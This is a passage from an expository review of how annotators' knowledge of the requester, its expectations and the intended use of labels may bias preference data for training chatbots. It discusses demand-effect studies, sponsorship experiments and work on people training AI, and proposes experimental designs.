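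Pooling the experiments, Woodley and colleagues concluded that the statements were unlikely to have shifted responses by more than 0.2 SD in either direction. Their results are close to those of de Quidt and colleagues, although their paper's title suggests a conflict. Woodley and colleagues mainly compared each treated group with the control group, whereas de Quidt and colleagues' figure of 0.13 SD is the gap between two groups who read opposite statements. The corresponding gaps in the three new experiments are about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.05 SD, all in the direction of the statements. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.12 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.23. This is a rough, unplanned calculation from the published figures, but it suggests that both teams may have observed the same small effect.

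The effect may also be larger among people who understood and remembered the sentence. In the dictator game, the two opposite statements changed the beliefs of about half the participants. If only those participants could have changed their behavior in response, the gap of 0.17 standard deviations across all participants implies a gap of about a third of a standard deviation among them. Annotators who study guidelines as part of their job are more likely to know what the requester wants than people who read one sentence before a short game.

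### Survey experiments and lotteries

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether participants who know a hypothesis help to confirm it. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, some of whom read a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. Knowing the hypothesis did not make the results support it more strongly.

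Most of these experiments have little in common with comparing two chatbot answers. In one, researchers tested whether participants were less willing to attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy. A participant who wanted to help had to work out what other participants were reading and adjust their answer to fit. An annotator who wants to please a requester can just pick the hedged answer. Mummolo and Peterson also measured whether the difference between two versions of a question changed. If every participant had shifted by the same amount in both versions, the shift would have cancelled out, but in a preference dataset it would remain.

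One of the five experiments is much closer to preference labelling than the others. Participants saw two news items side by side, with headlines and outlets chosen at random, and said which they would rather read. Some first read that the researchers expected people to choose outlets friendly to their own party, while others read that the researchers expected people to choose outlets critical of it. Neither statement detectably changed how much an outlet's politics affected participants' choices. This is some of the best evidence that people can know what a researcher expects from a choice between two texts and still choose what they like. The result may not carry over to chatbot feedback, because fewer people have firm views about how much a chatbot should hedge than about Fox News and MSNBC.

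Inattention may explain part of the result. Participants who weren't told the hypothesis picked it from a list 33% of the time on average, and stating it in full raised that by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey. Many people evidently forgot or never read what the researchers had told them minutes earlier. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raised this as an alternative explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's results. The objection is weaker against Woodley and colleagues, who changed far more people's beliefs and found the same pattern after accounting for attentiveness.

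In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the strong wording to test whether a dishonest researcher could produce a false result by asking one group for high numbers and another for low ones. In their laboratory sample of 236 undergraduates, the request appeared in red on the screen and a recorded voice read it aloud. The students valued a 1-in-10 chance of winning $10 at $1.87 on average, and those asked to go low valued it at $1.74. They valued a 9-in-10 chance at $6.33 on average, and those asked to go high valued it at $6.11. Opposite requests did not remove any of the three well-known effects they tested.

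When there was no real effect to remove, however, opposite requests in the larger online samples could create an apparent difference between two conditions that people otherwise treated alike. Similarly, when annotators like two chatbot answers about equally, a slight influence is enough to produce a winner.

A meta-analysis by Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025) combined 252 effects from decades of such experiments. On average, telling participants the hypothesis moved their responses towards it by 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.30), but the effects varied widely. According to Woodley and colleagues, most of the effects came from students tested in person, and effects were smaller in online studies. Most annotators also work online, but because the effects vary so much, nobody can use 0.21 or the lower online figure to correct a dataset.

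### Annotators who resist

Annotators who go along with the requester can cancel out those who resist, so there may be no gap between the two groups even if every annotator responded to what the requester said. Suppose all annotators have u = 0.4, half with λ = 0.8 and half with λ = −0.8. Whichever answer the requester says it expects, one half chooses the direct answer 77% of the time and the other half 40%, so both groups average 58%.

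De Quidt and colleagues looked for people who do the opposite of what they are asked by having 999 participants do a task twice, first without a request and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the direction of the request, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way. Correcting the ranges for that 5% barely changed them. However, the participants had at most a few dollars at stake, so they had little reason to resent the request.

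Resistance is more likely when the expectation offends people. Woodley and colleagues cite a study by Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) in which regular players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to the games. In Woodley and colleagues' third experiment, people who read that the images would reduce their warmth towards their own side varied more in how their ratings changed. This could happen if some complied and others resisted, but further analysis did not find two such groups. An annotator with strong views on abortion or immigration might well resist a requester who seemed to want a particular political slant, and averaging the results over all topics could hide this.

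### How much a small shift matters

Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect, and Woodley and colleagues used it as the limit below which a shift has little practical importance. That limit is reasonable for an experiment designed to detect large effects, but many choices in preference labelling are close, so a smaller shift could change them.

On the scale of the choice formula, 0.2 SD is about 0.36 units of log-odds. A shift of that size would change an even split between two answers to 59% against 41%. It would reduce the 60% majority for the direct ibuprofen answer to 51%, and reverse a majority of 55%. Clearer preferences would change less, with 90% agreement falling only to 86%.

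Woodley and colleagues' best estimate is much lower than this limit. Their Bayesian analysis puts the average shift from the control group at 0.04 SD, which would move an even split to 52%. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.13 SD, which would move it to 56%.

If all annotators shift by 0.2 SD towards hedging, the reward model learns to score hedged answers about 0.36 points too high. A developer who then trains a chatbot for high scores rewards hedging on every prompt where it is possible, including prompts where no annotator felt conflicted.

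### From experiments to paid annotation

The reassuring results come from participants who had little to gain by complying, whereas annotators who depend on a requester's approval have more at stake. Woodley and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour regardless of their answers, and suggest that anonymity, modest stakes and the lack of a personal relationship may explain why people ignored the statements. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researcher was worth about as much to their participants as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points in the key-pressing task.

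Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants a $0.25 bonus if their responses supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the effect of calling the country with nuclear weapons a democracy grew by 14 percentage points, and an effect in a welfare experiment grew by 5 points, which was borderline significant. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics, whose participants seemed less attentive. People who ignore a stated expectation may therefore act on it when paid to, at least if they are attentive. But requesters who approve or reject work do not usually announce a payment for one particular answer, so these figures do not directly measure the pressure on annotators.

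A need for approval may matter less than one would expect. Mechanical Turk workers need good approval ratings to get work, so de Quidt and colleagues checked whether they were more eager to please than members of the representative panel. The two groups responded almost identically. People also didn't respond more when the money at stake was imaginary, although going along with the researcher then cost them nothing. Annotators are in a similar position, since they lose nothing by picking the answer they like less. In the key-pressing task, however, the strong request had about three and a half times as much effect on people who received no bonus for their effort as on people who did.

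Guidelines create a more basic difference. Experimenters usually hide their hypotheses, and the 2026 review by de Quidt and colleagues concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. Requesters, by contrast, often write down what they want and correct annotators who depart from it. If the guidelines already praise caution, adding "we expect hedged answers" may give annotators no new information, and adding "we expect direct answers" may look like a mistake. The resulting range could be narrow and wrong, as it was for Ben. A requester would do better to try the treatment on new annotators or on a feature the guidelines do not mention, and to ask the annotators afterwards what they thought the requester wanted.

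Annotators may also have weaker opinions than the participants in these studies. Woodley and colleagues acknowledge that people may already have had clear views on generosity, animal welfare and their political allies, and that ambiguous tasks may leave more room for demand effects. Judging which of two explanations of a tax rule is better is often an ambiguous task.

### Preference labels that training can move

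Some experiments have tried to change preference labels themselves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared two short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules before labelling any pairs.

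There are at least two sensible ways to judge a path. One is by its partial return, which is the total points it has collected so far. The other is by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. A path that collects a coin can have a higher partial return than one that heads straight for the destination, even though heading for the destination is the better decision. The researchers tried three ways to get people's labels to match whichever standard the learning algorithm assumed.

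In the first experiment, with about 40 people in each group, some participants saw each path's partial return or its regret on the screen. The researchers did not tell them to use the numbers, but their labels moved significantly towards whichever standard they saw, compared with a control group. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and judge by it, and their labels again moved significantly towards it. When other participants trained this way labelled paths in a new game, the training in partial return still affected their labels, but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them out.

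The mildest change was to the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the question about immediate outcomes had a small but significant effect, but the one about decision-making did not. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", and this wording moved labels significantly towards a standard other than the one they intended.

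These experiments show that a requester can change preference labels without changing the options or the rules for scoring them, and that the changed labels can affect the system trained on them. In most comparisons, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that algorithms learned good behaviour more often from the influenced labels than from the control group's. However, the groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, although each participant supplied dozens. Labels from the same person tend to be similar, so the results are less certain than the reported significance suggests.

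They are also not clear cases of requester-pleasing. People who learned to judge by partial return were applying a standard the researchers had taught them, as Carla does with her guidelines. People asked about decision-making were answering a different question. The use of the numbers on the screen is harder to interpret. Participants might have used them because they saved effort, because they were informative, or because the researchers' decision to display them suggested that they mattered. Only the last would be a response to what the researchers seemed to want. To isolate it, an experimenter could keep the screen and the question "Which path do you prefer?" the same, and vary only a sentence about which kind of path the researchers expect people to choose.

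## Changing who the requester appears to be

In a demand treatment, researchers tell people outright what the requester expects. In ordinary work, annotators are more likely to know who is asking and infer what that requester expects, so some researchers have changed only the requester's name on the task. A null result from this design is harder to interpret. Almost all the evidence comes from opinion surveys.

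### Eight names on Mechanical Turk

White, Strezhnev and colleagues (2018) invented eight researchers for an experiment described in *Investigator Characteristics and Respondent Behavior in Online Surveys* and its online appendix. They chose names that Americans tend to associate with a race and a gender, such as Ebony Gaines and Connor Schroeder, and opened a Mechanical Turk account under each. They then posted the same political survey from all eight accounts, repeating the name on the consent form. Each person could see only one version, and 2,005 people finished. The team predicted that people would express less racial resentment to a researcher with a typically Black name, and more support for women's equality to one with a woman's name.

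The race suggested by the name made no significant difference to racial resentment, willingness to vote for a Black president, or support for public spending. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard deviations, extend about 2.5 points either side of the estimate for resentment (on a scale of 0 to 100), 2 points for the president question and 4 points for spending.

The results for gender are less clear. People who saw a woman's name were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to say that women should have an equal role, that they would vote for a woman as president, and that they wanted more public services. The p-value was just below 0.05 for the first question and just above it for the other two. After correcting for testing three questions, White and colleagues did not reject the hypothesis of no effect. Under their correction, a single result needed a p-value below about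 0.017 to be significant on its own, but all three would have been significant if the largest p-value had been below 0.05. The same people answered all three questions, so the results are not independent evidence of an effect. Still, they fit a small effect at least as well as none.

About 90% of respondents supported an equal role for women, so support had little room to rise. An increase of 2.6 points at that level is about 0.3 on the choice formula's log-odds scale, enough to turn an even split between two chatbot answers into 57% against 43%.

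White and colleagues concluded that they would probably have detected any effect larger than 5 points. That seems right as an average over the three gender questions, but not for each one. Opinions were most divided on the spending question, where a rough calculation using the study's assumptions suggests that an effect would have had to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

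In a separate experiment with about 1,000 people, the team used a generic account and put the researcher's name only on the consent form. They found no significant effects, with p-values for gender between 0.19 and 0.66. Fewer people may have noticed the name, but the sample was also half the size of the other experiment's, so the two experiments do not clearly disagree.

### Universities, firms and political parties

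Leeper and Thorson (2019), in *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, varied whether a university or a marketing firm appeared to sponsor an online survey, with light and heavy versions of each treatment and a control. They looked for low-effort answers, responses to demand characteristics, and answers that make the respondent look good. They found no evidence that the apparent sponsor affected response quality, whether or not respondents had much experience with surveys.

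How reassuring this is depends partly on group size. With n people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. That is 0.25 SD with 250 people per group and 0.125 SD with 1,000. The latter is roughly the sensitivity White and colleagues had for each comparison before their correction. Leeper and Thorson have released their data and code, so anyone can calculate the detectable difference for each of their outcomes. Another problem is that neither a university nor a marketing firm has an obvious stake in what people say about politics, and a larger sample would not solve this.

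A political party does have answers it would like to hear. In *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) ran three experiments in which some people learned that a survey had a partisan sponsor. One of the experiments also varied the sponsor. They expected dramatic effects but found only minor ones. This is better evidence that people can know who is asking, have a fair idea of what the sponsor wants to hear, and still answer much as they would have anyway. But views about parties, like views about news outlets, are firmer than most people's views about chatbot answers.

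### Studies that found an effect

In Galesic and Tourangeau (2007), *What is Sexual Harassment?*, some respondents received a survey from a feminist organisation that fights sexual harassment, and others received it from a neutral research institute. The sponsor significantly affected how respondents understood and answered the questions.

Galesic and Tourangeau give three possible reasons. Respondents may try to cooperate by giving the answers they think will be most useful. They may use the sponsor's identity to interpret ambiguous questions. Or the sponsor's name may make relevant incidents easier to remember. Only the first resembles requester-pleasing, and the researchers concluded that all three might have contributed.

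Respondents can try to be useful to a researcher without saying what the researcher would like to be true. In *Telling what they want to know*, Norenzayan and Schwarz (1999) asked college students to explain cases of mass murder. The questionnaire identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and the students tended to fit their explanations to the researcher's field. A student who believes that both upbringing and character matter can honestly mention the one that seems relevant. Similarly, an annotator may pay more attention to accuracy for a medical school and to tone for a customer service company, without hiding an opinion from either.

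A sponsor can also give people a reason to answer strategically. In an online survey in Mexico, about 3,500 people aged 40 to 50 said how much they would pay for a product that slightly reduced their risk of dying. Each person saw one of seven logos, or none, on every page. People who saw the Environment Ministry's logo offered 22% to 25% less than people who saw neither ministry's logo. Those who saw the Health Ministry's logo offered 13% to 17% less, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Respondents may have suspected that a ministry would later charge for the product, or felt that the government should help to pay. The survey compared many pairs of logos, so some differences could have arisen by chance, but it suggests that a change of sponsor can alter answers even when people aren't trying to please the sponsor.

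### When the name makes no difference

Annotators may give the same labels whichever company's name is on the task because they did not notice the name, because they noticed it but had no idea which answer the company would prefer, or because they had a good idea and ignored it. The labels show that annotators resist the requester's wishes, which in the model means that λ is small, only in the third case.

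White and colleagues could not tell these apart. Their attention checks, which 85% to 88% of respondents passed, tested whether respondents read the questions. White and colleagues also asked respondents what they thought the research was about, but not whether they remembered the researcher's name. If only one respondent in five had noticed the name, an effect of 0.4 SD among them would have appeared as 0.08 SD in the whole sample, too small for the study to detect reliably.

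A better check is to ask annotators two questions after the last label. First, they choose the requester's name from a list that includes "don't know". If annotators who saw different names give similar answers, the treatment failed. Second, they guess which of two responses the requester would prefer. If they remember the name but their guesses do not depend on it, the name did not suggest a particular preference. If the guesses differ by name but the labels do not, annotators probably knew what the requester wanted and did not act on it, though some may have complied while others resisted.

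The second question is best put to a separate group who have seen the same instructions but labelled nothing, because people who have just chosen the hedged answer might justify it by saying that the company wanted hedging. Comparing only the labels of people who remembered the name could also mislead, since careful readers may have different tastes from everyone else. Random assignment only guarantees a fair comparison between the full groups.

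### Who accepts the task

A requester's name can also change who takes part. Imagine that half of the available annotators choose hedged answers 70% of the time and the other half choose them 30% of the time. If both halves are equally likely to accept a task, annotators choose hedged answers 50% of the time overall. Suppose a company known for caution then advertises the task under its own name, and 60% of those who accept come from the first half. The overall rate rises to 54%, even though no annotator has changed an answer to please the company.

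*Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* tested this with people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American charity, was already known. The researchers mailed them the same survey in the name of either the charity or the University of Michigan. Supporters were more likely to reply in both cases, but the resulting bias on questions related to that support was greater when the survey came in the charity's name.

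Even a researcher's gender can affect who replies. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review, combined two trials with 720 participants and found that the odds of a reply were 45% lower when an online questionnaire came from a man. Annotators may also be selective about whom they work for. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which surveyed 207 American workers on Mechanical Turk, reports that workers who trust a requester are more likely to accept tasks with unusual payment schemes, such as low basic pay and a high bonus.

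White and colleagues planned for this problem. They first recruited 4,659 workers, randomly assigned each to a name, and showed each only the survey posted under that name, so they knew how many people each name attracted. The counts differed by more than chance would explain, from 443 for the white men's names to 574 for the white women's, but the differences did not follow race or gender overall. Black names attracted 1,019 people and white names 1,017, while men's names attracted 994 and women's 1,042.

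The men's names may have attracted more men, who made up 51% of respondents in that group and 47% in the other. This could explain only a little of the possible gender effect. Even if women had been 20 points more likely than men to support equality, this 4-point difference would have changed the result by less than a point.

Statistical adjustment is only a partial remedy because it can't remove differences that researchers haven't measured. *Advertising Online Surveys on Social Media* controlled for demographic and political differences when comparing the quality of responses from people recruited through different advertisements, but few researchers would think to measure a preference for hedged answers.

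It is safer to advertise the task from a neutral account, and to assign and reveal the requester's name only after people have accepted. Some people may still leave when they see the name, so the researcher has to count them. In the experiment that used only the consent form, about 8% of people who saw a man's name did not finish, compared with 9% of those who saw a woman's. Because these losses were small and similar, selective dropout is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

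Selection still affects the dataset when a developer recruits annotators under its own name. But selection is different from requester-pleasing, and telling annotators that there are no right answers would not correct it.

### The same pairs for four requesters

A comparable test for preference labels would have annotators judge the same pairs of responses for a named AI developer, a rival developer, a university or an unnamed requester. A brief search found no experiment that varied the requester's identity in this way in AI labelling.

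The test needs pairs of responses on which the requesters' wishes clearly conflict. One way to create them is to label one response in each pair as the developer's and the other as the rival's, assigning the labels at random so that text quality cannot explain a preference for either company's label. Annotators who simply like one brand should choose it whoever the requester is, so the researcher would look at how the choice changes with the requester.

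Annotators who want to please the requester should favour responses with the developer's mark when working for the developer and responses with the rival's mark when working for the rival. Changing the requester could also change how annotators understand the task. For example, if they assume that a university cares more about sources than either company does, they would choose the better-sourced response more often for the university, whichever company's mark it carried. The invented figures below show the two patterns.

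| Share of choices | Developer | Rival | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing: response marked as the developer's | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| Changed reading: better-sourced response | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The first row uses a λ of 0.12, the value implied by the average response to de Quidt and colleagues' weak demand treatment. A researcher would need about 1,090 independent labels per requester to have an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point gap. If each annotator judged 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's labels were 0.05, about 106 annotators per requester would be enough, or 425 in all.

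Asking the question in two ways would help separate the explanations. Half of the annotators could read "Which response is better?" and the other half "Which response would you rather receive if you had asked this yourself?" The second wording is more specific, so the requester's name should have less effect on how annotators interpret the question. Any difference caused by interpretation should therefore shrink, while a difference caused by a wish to please could remain. The test is imperfect because the second wording also emphasises the annotator's own view, which may make some people more candid.

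Leaving the requester unnamed is useful mainly for comparison with ordinary practice. Annotators may still guess that a large AI company is behind the task, so the researcher should ask them who they thought the requester was. If annotators believe that a developer wants honest criticism of its own model, an equal split would not show that they ignored its wishes.

White and colleagues used invented names and told participants so afterwards. A test with real companies could avoid deception if each company commissioned a share of the labels, so that every annotator saw the real requester's name. The companies would also have to offer the same pay and rules for rejecting work, or a difference between their labels might reflect the terms of the job. The researcher should tell every annotator the same thing about how the labels will be used, because that can change answers too.

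## Telling annotators what their answers will be used for

People sometimes choose differently because of what their choices will teach a machine. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, swipes quickly past some social media videos so that the recommendation system shows her fewer like them, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. Her viewing record therefore reflects what she wants the system to learn as well as what interests her. An annotator who knows that a label will train a chatbot can also choose it to influence what the chatbot learns. Treiman and two colleagues tested how far people go to influence an AI when doing so costs them money.

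### Turning down money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both receive the suggested amounts; otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

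Participants recruited on Prolific played 24 rounds as responder, with $10 to divide each time. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. Participants earned a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and nothing otherwise.

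In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. In every round, a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them. The researchers did not explain how the AI would learn or what they hoped it would learn. A control group of 103 people heard nothing about training. The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but both groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

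They could have been acting out of self-interest, because the bonus rate in the later session was 15%. If the AI learned to offer them $5 instead of $2, they would gain 45 cents in the round that counted, while accepting a $2 offer in the earlier session earned them 10 cents at most. The second experiment therefore added 107 people who knew that only other participants would face the AI they trained. Another 127 expected to face it themselves, and 101 formed the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two.

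The published test statistics imply that the training group differed from the control group by about 0.36 SD in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was about 0.62 SD for people training an AI they would face themselves and 0.69 SD for people training one that others would face. A person's acceptance rate must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how much these rates can vary. The training group therefore rejected unfair offers at most 18 percentage points more often than the control group in the first experiment, and the two training groups at most 31 and 35 points more often in the second. The data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.3 SD between those two training groups.

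These effects are large compared with those of demand treatments, such as the average shift of 0.04 SD that Woodley and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because Treiman and colleagues averaged 12 unfair offers per person, which removes some random variation and makes a given change look larger in standard deviations. Still, a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

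### Why they turned it down

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. People again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In one, the researchers removed the webcam picture in case it had made people feel watched. The effect remained, but participants still knew that someone would use their choices.

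According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the team told some participants in another variation that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained, and the results were very similar. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation, that participants wanted to make the AI fair. If they had rejected offers in order to protect whoever faced the AI next, the effect should have shrunk. The result also weakens an explanation that Treiman and colleagues had proposed, that participants trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. Some participants may, however, have imagined the AI being used outside the study.

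The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested that the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have just brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this idea in three experiments by changing the AI's role. Participants still accepted or rejected offers, but some now trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, either from them or from other participants. If you accept $2 out of $10, for example, you earn $2 and teach the AI to accept the same split, so you can keep $8 when you make it an offer later. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them was the profitable choice both now and later. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people rely more on intuition than on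 deliberate calculation when they train an AI.

Other evidence links rejection with intuition. In one study in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 306 participants each responded to 20 offers, and those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers accepted more of them. The 2025 experiments count against one kind of deliberation, calculated greed, but they do not rule out another, deliberate teaching. A participant could think carefully, decide that an AI should stand up to unfair offers, and reject them despite the cost.

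People also do not always make sacrifices to train an AI better. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants' choices about sharing money trained an algorithm that affected later participants' earnings. Participants who knew this were more generous only when the algorithm might also harm them. Perhaps the difference is that rejecting an unfair offer lets people punish someone who treated them badly, a satisfaction they do not get from sharing more of their own money.

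### Teaching as a third motive

Teaching, where annotators choose the answer they think the model should learn, is not clearly either requester-pleasing or genuine preference. A sixth annotator, Farid, would rather receive the direct answer about ibuprofen, but he chooses the hedged one because he knows his label will train a chatbot and he worries about users with kidney disease. He doesn't know what the company wants and would make the same choice if it wanted directness.

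The choice formula needs another term to describe him. Let g be what the annotator wants the chatbot to learn, from −1 for hedging to +1 for directness, and let τ be the weight given to that goal. Then

P(direct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + λb + τg))).

With u = 0.4, λ = 0, τ = 0.8 and g = −1, Farid chooses the direct answer 40% of the time. An annotator with the same leaning who defers to a company that wants hedging (λ = 0.8, b = −1) also chooses it 40% of the time.

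By the definition used so far, Farid's label counts as a genuine preference, because he would choose it no matter what the requester wanted. But it does not record which answer he would like to receive. His label is correct if the company asked which answer a chatbot should give to the public, but misleading if it asked which answer he would rather receive. Many tasks ask only which response is better, so annotators can interpret the question either way.

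Some teaching is misleading on both readings. An annotator who thinks chatbots are generally too cautious might choose the direct answer even for a question where caution is better for everyone, hoping to make the model less cautious. Teaching can also be hostile to the requester. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

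### Counting cells for medicine or for nothing

Knowing what labels are for can also affect how carefully people work. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk and asked them to click the centre of each of 90 cells in an image. The workers did not know they were in an experiment, so the setting was closer to ordinary annotation than the ultimatum game was.

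One group watched a video in which they were thanked for their help and told that researchers had more medical images than they could label. This group heard words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before starting. The second group received no explanation and looked for "objects of interest". The third received the same instructions as the second and was also told that nobody would keep their labels. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop at any time.

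| | Medical purpose | No stated purpose | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre (average per worker) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Rating of how meaningful the task was (out of 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Compared with giving no explanation, telling workers the medical purpose significantly increased participation and the share who labelled five or more images, but not accuracy. Discarding the labels had no clear effect on the amount of work, but it reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points when every image counted equally. The drop is smaller in the table because the table weights workers equally, however many images they labelled. The effect on participation was borderline (p = 0.057).

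The quality results cover only workers who stayed. Chandler and Kapelner suspected that those who left the third group would have done worse work. If so, the true loss of accuracy was larger. They also point out that workers had no incentive to be careful if nobody would check their labels. The warning therefore removed both the purpose of the work and the risk of being checked. Removing the risk of being checked may have had the larger effect, since workers who received the warning did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than those who received no explanation.

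Each cell has a true centre, so this study measures workers' care and effort rather than their opinions. It cannot show whether being told of a medical purpose makes people favour one kind of answer. For example, workers who feared missing a tumour might have clicked on more doubtful shapes, but the accuracy measure would not detect this because it counts only the real cells that workers found.

When annotators take more care, their labels can shift as if their opinions had changed. For example, an annotator who concentrates more after learning that the labels will train a medical chatbot might choose the direct answer 60% of the time instead of 55%. But extra care can only strengthen an existing majority, while teaching and requester-pleasing can reverse it.

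### Telling teaching from pleasing

A researcher can separate the two motives by independently varying what annotators are told about the requester's expectations and about how their labels will be used. Half of the annotators read that their labels will train a chatbot, and the other half read that their labels will only go into a published survey of people's tastes. Within each half, some read that the requester expects direct answers, and others read that it expects hedged ones. The table shows the formula's predictions for annotators with u = 0.4 who fully believe both statements.

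| Use of the labels | Requester expects | Pleasing (λ = 0.8, τ = 0) | Teaching caution (λ = 0, τ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot | Direct answers | 77% | 40% |
| Training a chatbot | Hedged answers | 40% | 40% |
| Survey of tastes | Direct answers | 77% | 60% |
| Survey of tastes | Hedged answers | 40% | 60% |

Annotators who want to please the requester adjust their labels to what the requester expects, while those who want to teach the model adjust them to how the labels will be used. The most informative group is told that its labels will train a chatbot for a requester who expects direct answers, because the two motives then push the labels in opposite directions.

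Telling the comparison group that their answers are for a survey is better than telling them the labels will be thrown away, because it gives them a reason to be careful too. The researcher should still include some pairs in which one answer contains an obvious mistake. If one group misses more of these mistakes, part of the difference between the groups may come from effort. The guidelines also have to be the same for both groups, whereas OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT changed between training and evaluation.

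Disagreement among annotators is another clue to whether they are pleasing the requester or teaching the chatbot. Annotators who want to please the same requester should shift their labels in roughly the same direction if they agree about what it wants, while those who want to teach the chatbot should shift towards their own ideas of how it should behave, which may conflict. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone has a similar idea of a fair split, so the effects added up. With chatbot answers, one annotator may want to teach caution and another directness, so their shifts could cancel out even if both are teaching. After the last label, the researcher can ask each annotator how the chatbot should respond and what the requester seemed to want, then check which answer better predicts how much the labels differ between uses. This check is only supporting evidence, because annotators may adjust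 their answers to justify their labels.

A similar test would clarify the results of the ultimatum experiments. The researchers could tell some of the people training an AI that they expect trainers to accept most offers. If those people still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, requester-pleasing could not explain the difference, because they would be going against what the researchers said they expected.

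### When the first instruction lasts

Having each annotator label some pairs to train a chatbot and then others for a survey could be more efficient, because comparing each person's labels across the two conditions removes differences in taste between people. However, this design assumes that annotators can disregard the first instruction during the second task.

In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again two or three days after their first session and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Although the first session had lasted only about five minutes, those who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or may have doubted that the training had stopped.

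Suppose Farid chooses direct answers 40% of the time when training a chatbot, but would choose them 60% of the time if he had never trained one. The true effect is 20 points. If he labels for training first and the effect lasts completely, he also chooses direct answers 40% of the time in the survey, and the researcher finds no difference. If he takes the survey first, he chooses them 60% of the time there and 40% in training, and the researcher finds the full effect. Giving half of the annotators each order does not solve the problem, because the two results average 10 points, half the true effect.

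Comparing the two orders can show that the first condition affected later labels, although tiredness or practice could also cause a difference. Randomly assigning annotators to conditions and comparing only their first set of labels gives a safer estimate. This requires more people, but no earlier condition can affect those labels. When de Quidt and colleagues had people repeat a task, they made their request only the second time, so the request could not affect the first answer. With that order, people may still repeat their first answer out of habit.

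Effects can also carry over between different tasks. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people treated unfairly by an algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair person in the next game. Similarly, annotators who have spent months training chatbots may keep choosing what a chatbot should learn, even when told that the labels are for a survey. The two groups would then look alike, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the use of the labels makes no difference. Testing new annotators, who lack this experience, would be fairer.

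Persistence also makes it harder to say what a genuine preference is. If Farid chooses hedged answers for the chatbot's sake for long enough, he may come to like them. The effect would then have moved from τ to u in the formula, and no later experiment on Farid alone could recover his original preference.

### Who reads the notice

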